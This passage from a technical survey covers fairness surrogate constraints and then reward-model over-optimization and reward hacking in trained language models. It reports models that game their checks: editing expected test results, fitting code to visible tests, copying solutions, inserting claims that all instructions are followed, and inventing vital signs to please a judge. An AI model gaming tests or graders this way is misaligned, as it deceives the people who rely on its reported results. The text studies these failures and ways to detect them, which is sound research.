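In the example, γ is 0.269 for the plain sigmoid, which gives a bound of 0.224 + 0.538 = 0.76. For the steeper sigmoid, γ is 0.0067 and the bound is 0.604, just above the true gap of 0.6.

Yao and colleagues state a smaller bound, ε/2 + γ, and Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) later give ε + γ in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*. Neither bound holds in general. If a model accepts everyone in one group with a sigmoid value of 0.9 and rejects everyone in the other with a value of 0.1, then ε is 0.8, γ is 0.1 and the true gap is 1, but the two formulas give 0.5 and 0.9.

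The guarantee is weaker when many scores fall near the threshold, where the sigmoid is close to ½. Each person with such a score adds an error of at most ½, so if 5 percent of each group is near the threshold, the bound rises by at most 0.05. The guarantee applies to any model that satisfies the surrogate constraint, even if training did not find the most accurate one.

Raw scores are unbounded, so no fixed γ exists, and equal average scores guarantee nothing about acceptance rates. An earlier theorem links the two, but only under a condition on the trained model's scores. Lohaus and colleagues note that one can check this condition only after training, when the true gap is just as easy to calculate. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) similarly objects that existing surrogate methods either enforce only an approximation of the fairness constraint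 or do not apply to neural networks.

Checking that the final classifier respects a limit therefore requires counting its acceptances in each group, preferably on new data. The bounds above apply only to the people in the sample. For a fixed classifier, the standard error of the measured gap is at most ½√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 1,000 people in each group it is at most 0.022, and with 1,000 in one and 100 in the other it is at most 0.052. In the second case, a measured gap of 0.03 is weak evidence that the true gap is below 0.05.

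### Requested and achieved limits on disparate impact

Khatti and colleagues tested whether a tighter surrogate produces models that meet a limit the user sets in advance. They limited disparate impact, measured as the lower acceptance rate divided by the higher one. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law, this ratio should be at least 0.8. A model that accepts 50 percent of one group would therefore have to accept between 40 and 62.5 percent of the other.

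They compared a sigmoid with a "smoothed step", a straight ramp from 0 to 1 with rounded corners. They used an algorithm that treats the limit as a hard constraint at every training step, rather than adding a penalty to the loss. They trained a small neural network on the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, and a linear model on records of law students, with race as the protected attribute.

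| Surrogate | Achieved ratio compared with the requested one |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid, unscaled | Far from the request |
| Smoothed step, unscaled | Slightly off |
| Sigmoid, input multiplied by 50 | Close match |
| Smoothed step, input multiplied by 50 | Close match |

The unscaled sigmoid failed because its inputs span too narrow a range. Its input is the model's predicted probability minus the acceptance threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, where the sigmoid only runs from 0.38 to 0.62. Even a model that confidently accepts all of one group and rejects all of the other has a surrogate ratio of 0.38 / 0.62 = 0.61, so it would satisfy a requested minimum of 0.6. The unscaled ramp covers nearly the full range from 0 to 1. With its input scaled by 50, the sigmoid reaches 0.993 at a probability of 0.6.

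Only the higher requested ratios test the method. The constraint had no effect until the requested ratio reached 0.7 to 0.8 on the law data and 0.3 to 0.4 on Adult, because ordinary training already met lower limits. These thresholds are close to the ratios in the true labels, which are 0.78 for the law data and 0.36 for Adult. Adult is therefore the harder test, since a limit of 0.8 requires more than twice the ratio in its labels.

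At a limit of 0.8, the actual decisions met the constraint on both data sets, with accuracies of 90.1 percent on the law data and 81.4 percent on Adult. These results are for the training data, though Khatti and colleagues report similar ones for test data. The accuracy on the law data is only one percentage point higher than the 89.1 percent obtained by predicting success for every student, which also gives perfect parity. On Adult, adding a second fairness constraint lowered accuracy to 75.7 percent, almost the same as predicting a low income for everyone (75.6 percent).

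Khatti and colleagues could also change the ratio by limiting the covariance. But a user can't know in advance which covariance limit gives a ratio of 0.8, so they would have to train several models and measure the ratio for each.

### Steeper surrogates and vanishing gradients

As with the smoothed error rate, a steeper sigmoid is more accurate but almost flat away from the threshold. With a scaling factor of 50, its slope is about 12 for a person with a predicted probability of 0.51 and about 0.0000001 for one at 0.9. Yao and colleagues warn that such small slopes make training harder, and they tried factors only up to 16. They argue that a moderate factor is enough, since the guarantee still holds with a few people near the threshold.

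Khatti and colleagues did not find training harder with larger factors, and their results improved. The two factors are not directly comparable, because Yao's scores have no upper limit, while Khatti's inputs never exceed 1 in size. Vanishing gradients may also do less harm in a constraint than in an objective, because cross-entropy still supplies a gradient for every example. The constraint only has to move enough people across the threshold, and those closest to it have the largest gradients and are the easiest to move. This would not help if the model were already confident about nearly everyone, because the constraint would then have almost no gradient, even if it were badly violated.

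Tighter surrogates also took more computing time. On Adult, 500 passes through the data on a laptop took an average of 149 minutes with the covariance constraint, 217 with the sigmoid and 380 with the smoothed step. Khatti and colleagues argue that users save more time than this by not having to search for the right penalty weight. In their tests on the law data, a larger penalty did not always produce a fairer model.

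## Reports from language models trained on checkers and learned rewards

A bank can test a classifier for demographic parity by counting acceptances in each group, but nobody can count how often a chatbot's answer is what its reader needed, or fully check whether a program does everything its user had in mind. Developers of language models therefore train on something a computer can score, usually after several successive substitutions.

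### From intention to training objective

For a chatbot, people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they choose. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to raise the reward model's score. For code, developers write tests, and a program runs them on each solution. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, the reward often comes from a second language model that grades each answer, sometimes against a written list of criteria (a rubric).

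| Substitution | Chatbot | Code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention → measure | Helpful answers → answers that raters choose | Working software → a thorough set of tests | Metric gap |
| Measure → reward | Raters' choices → the reward model's score | The thorough tests → the tests that run during training | Surrogate gap |
| Reward → objective | Average score → the clipped, reweighted loss | Pass rate → the clipped, reweighted loss | Surrogate gap |

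*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. This was a metric gap, because the raters approved of the behavior and even a perfect model of their choices would have rewarded it.

The same flaw can count as either gap, depending on how developers evaluate the finished model. If they train it with rewards from a weak set of tests and evaluate it with a thorough set, the difference between the two sets is a surrogate gap. If they also use the weak tests for evaluation, the difference is a metric gap, and they may never notice it.

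### Over-optimization of reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the gap between raters' choices and the reward model. Because human labels were too expensive, they replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained and tested smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

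They optimized the proxy score with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. They measured the amount of optimization in both cases by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

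With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Both curves rise and then fall, even though the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n sampling, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the gain falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

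Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves fell later. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. A penalty on the KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the answers become more unusual. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better from data in which no answer was too long. Random errors alone cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, selecting answers for a high proxy score still raises the gold score by an average of half a point for each point of proxy score.

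Because the gold model defines the right answer, this experiment isolates the surrogate gap. Gao and colleagues say the experiment leaves out the mismatch between people's labels and their intentions.

### Later measurements

Over-optimization does not require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

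Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, each possible answer has a normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

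average gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with M follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best choice is therefore no better than the best of about 2pM relevant answers, and the expected maximum of N normal variables grows only as √(2 log N). The formula also suggests that K, the amount of optimization, should grow with log M, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

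The test used a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent. Returns diminish sharply on either curve, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. The experiment selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model against the proxies. Its preferences came from the gold model, not from people.

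A model's accuracy can fall even while the KL divergence is small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO whose reward rose while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, when the KL divergence was still below 0.01.

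### Rare outputs that a judge overrates

A reward model can match human judgments on nearly every ordinary answer and still be dangerous to optimize. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each output by exp(b × reward), where b is the strength of the optimization, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose 3 percent of a model's outputs are bad, and the reward model scores them one point higher than the good ones. At b = 4, their probability grows by a factor of 55 relative to the others, and they make up 63 percent of the outputs. Consistent with this, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among highly scored outputs. Errors in ranking the worst outputs do little harm because training makes those outputs less likely anyway.

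Optimizing a proxy reward can raise the true reward before lowering it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a calculated example with five possible outputs, in which the proxy overrates two rare, poor ones. As optimization gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40.

Experts can label some outputs to correct a flawed judge, but a random sample of ordinary outputs will rarely include the bad ones. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose envelope sampling, in which experts label outputs that a model would produce after optimization against the flawed judge, with extra weight on the less probable ones.

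One test used a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A judge model scored the notes for completeness, and so overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Another language model, GPT-5.6, graded eight notes and rewrote the judge's instructions accordingly. The two training conditions differed only in where those eight notes came from.

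| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected on ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The two trained models differed in quality by 0.095 (95 percent interval 0.049 to 0.150). This is good evidence that the choice of notes mattered and that a better surrogate can remove this kind of damage. However, training with the better judge hardly improved on the untrained model, and no doctor rated the notes.

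### Errors by the grader and omissions in the rubric

A poor result after training on a rubric can have two causes. The grading model may credit criteria that the answer does not meet (a surrogate gap), or the rubric may leave out something that matters (a metric gap). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. They trained one version with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models applied the same rubrics to the same answers. At regular intervals during training, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

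| Grader | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied a required statement without making it, or when it merely covered the right topic. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

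Mahmoud and colleagues then had strong models compare answers without a rubric. These judges preferred the untrained model even to the one trained with the strong grader, whereas judges with the rubric preferred the trained model. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The stronger grader therefore reduced the surrogate gap but left a metric gap. The evidence for the metric gap is weaker because the judges without a rubric were also language models, whose preferences may differ from those of patients or doctors.

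Rubrics also create a surrogate gap through partial credit. If an instruction has three requirements and an answer meets two, the reward is usually 2/3, although the user may consider the answer a failure. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) call this difference the relaxation gap in *Soft-SVeRL*. They prove that, under certain conditions, grading item by item gives a more accurate gradient than a single verdict, mainly because errors on separate items partly cancel out. For a failed answer, the condition depends on how close it came to passing. Suppose there are 10 items and the grader is right 90 percent of the time on each. If the answer meets 5 items, the proof supports item-by-item grading only when a single verdict would wrongly accept such answers at least 28 percent of the time. If it meets 9, the threshold is 70 percent.

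Dash and colleagues also tried letting a model grade its own answers during training. Its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent within 400 steps, because the same weights produced both the answers and the grades. Training could raise the reward by making the model approve its own answers more often. To prevent this, they added graded examples with known answers and a penalty for approving everything.

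Another fix is to make the rubric check for the exploit. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model misled the grader by adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The developers added two criteria that check for this kind of trick, and they report that this solved the problem, but give no rates. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template cannot reliably earn the full reward.

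### Programs that pass the tests without doing the task

Models can find shortcuts even when the reward comes from tests, which seem safer than a grading model because a program either passes or fails them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, gives the most detailed account of this from a large developer. The team trained models to fix real bugs from GitHub, with the tests from the original fix as the reward. The models found shortcuts even though the team had already removed later versions of the code from the training environments and, where possible, cut off internet access.

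| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing the expected test results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Finding a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Finding a copy of the solution was the most successful shortcut, so training on the pass rate would tend to encourage it. The other figures do not show that tampering makes success less likely, because models may tamper more when a task is hard.

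The team then added a judge model, which filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or tests that did not match them, and a monitor, which examined how the model had reached its solution. With both in place, the rate of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent across three versions of the SWE-bench benchmark, and the rate solved honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. If both are shares of all tasks, real success rose by 20 points while the apparent success rate fell from 69 to 61 percent, so the improved model would have looked worse on pass rate alone. The two changes were measured together, so these figures do not separate their effects.

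Other companies publish rates for finished models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for coding problems that have no honest solution. The model cheated on 37.5 percent of them, and on 20.0 percent when the prompt discouraged cheating. Both rates were lower than those of all previous models. There was no controlled comparison, so the rates do not show what caused the model's behaviour. Anthropic also chose which evaluations to publish.

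Rates from different reports are hard to compare. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts confirmed cheating only among solutions that pass the visible tests. If 40 of 100 solutions pass and 10 of those contain memorized answers, the rate is 25 percent. Dividing by all 100 solutions would give 10 percent, but by that method a model that failed every test would have a rate of zero and appear honest.

*Countdown-Code* also warns that a program can pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones without any cheating. *SpecBench* (2026) found that some coding agents cheated by memorizing the tests in lookup tables, while others failed without cheating because they built features that worked separately but not together. The gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests grew with task complexity.

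### A controlled comparison of weak and thorough tests

One experiment does have a control group. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on 250 short programming tasks, with either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 105 per task). Everything else was identical, and Zhang had registered the main analysis in advance.

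The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the larger set, and found that about 48 percent were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the larger set. The model trained on the weak tests still scored only 0.2 points below the other model on new tasks. The statistical upper limit for the difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 points Zhang had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

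The false rewards also became no more common during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong programs. Training apparently did not teach the model to look for weaknesses in the tests. This contrasts with the rubric experiments, where the weak grader's errors became more frequent, and with the Qwen models' shortcuts. Zhang's models were small and had no repository or internet connection to search for solutions, the tasks were short, and training lasted only 400 steps. The average difference was similar for two other small models. The experiment shows that faulty tests can be nearly harmless, but not what a stronger model would do with them.

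### Pass@1 and pass@k after training

Even with a perfect checker, training can improve one measure at the expense of another. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The trained models had a higher pass@1, but the base models caught up when given many attempts per problem.

When a model's strategies compete, training can raise the average pass@1 by making the usual strategy more common, while lowering the pass rate on problems that need a different one. If a model solves a hard problem 1 percent of the time before training, it has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the pass rate to 0.1 percent, that chance drops to 23 percent.

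Whether this is a loss depends on the use. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that people often ask a model several times and pick the best result, and for them pass@1 is only a surrogate for pass@k. A common remedy is to reduce the weight of problems that the model already solves often. They show that multiplying GRPO's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the pass rate, amounts to maximizing

arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p))

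A problem with a 1 percent pass rate then gets 30 times the weight of one with a 90 percent pass rate, compared with 3 times under ordinary GRPO. The Kimi 1.5 developers used a sampling method with nearly the same effect.

Yue and colleagues' result raises the question of whether reinforcement learning can add abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Zhang found that the untrained model already produced the falsely rewarded programs, which fits the second view, though only for small models and short training. The MaxRL results suggest that the amount of narrowing depends on the objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that models trained with a different weighting needed up to 20 times fewer samples than GRPO models to reach the same pass@k. But this compares two trained models, so it does not show that either can solve problems the untrained model could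 not.

Pass@k can also overstate what the untrained model can do. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including it, and a checker that tests only the final number counts this as a success. Comparisons at large k are therefore more convincing for programs with thorough tests or for formal proofs, where a lucky guess is much less likely to pass.
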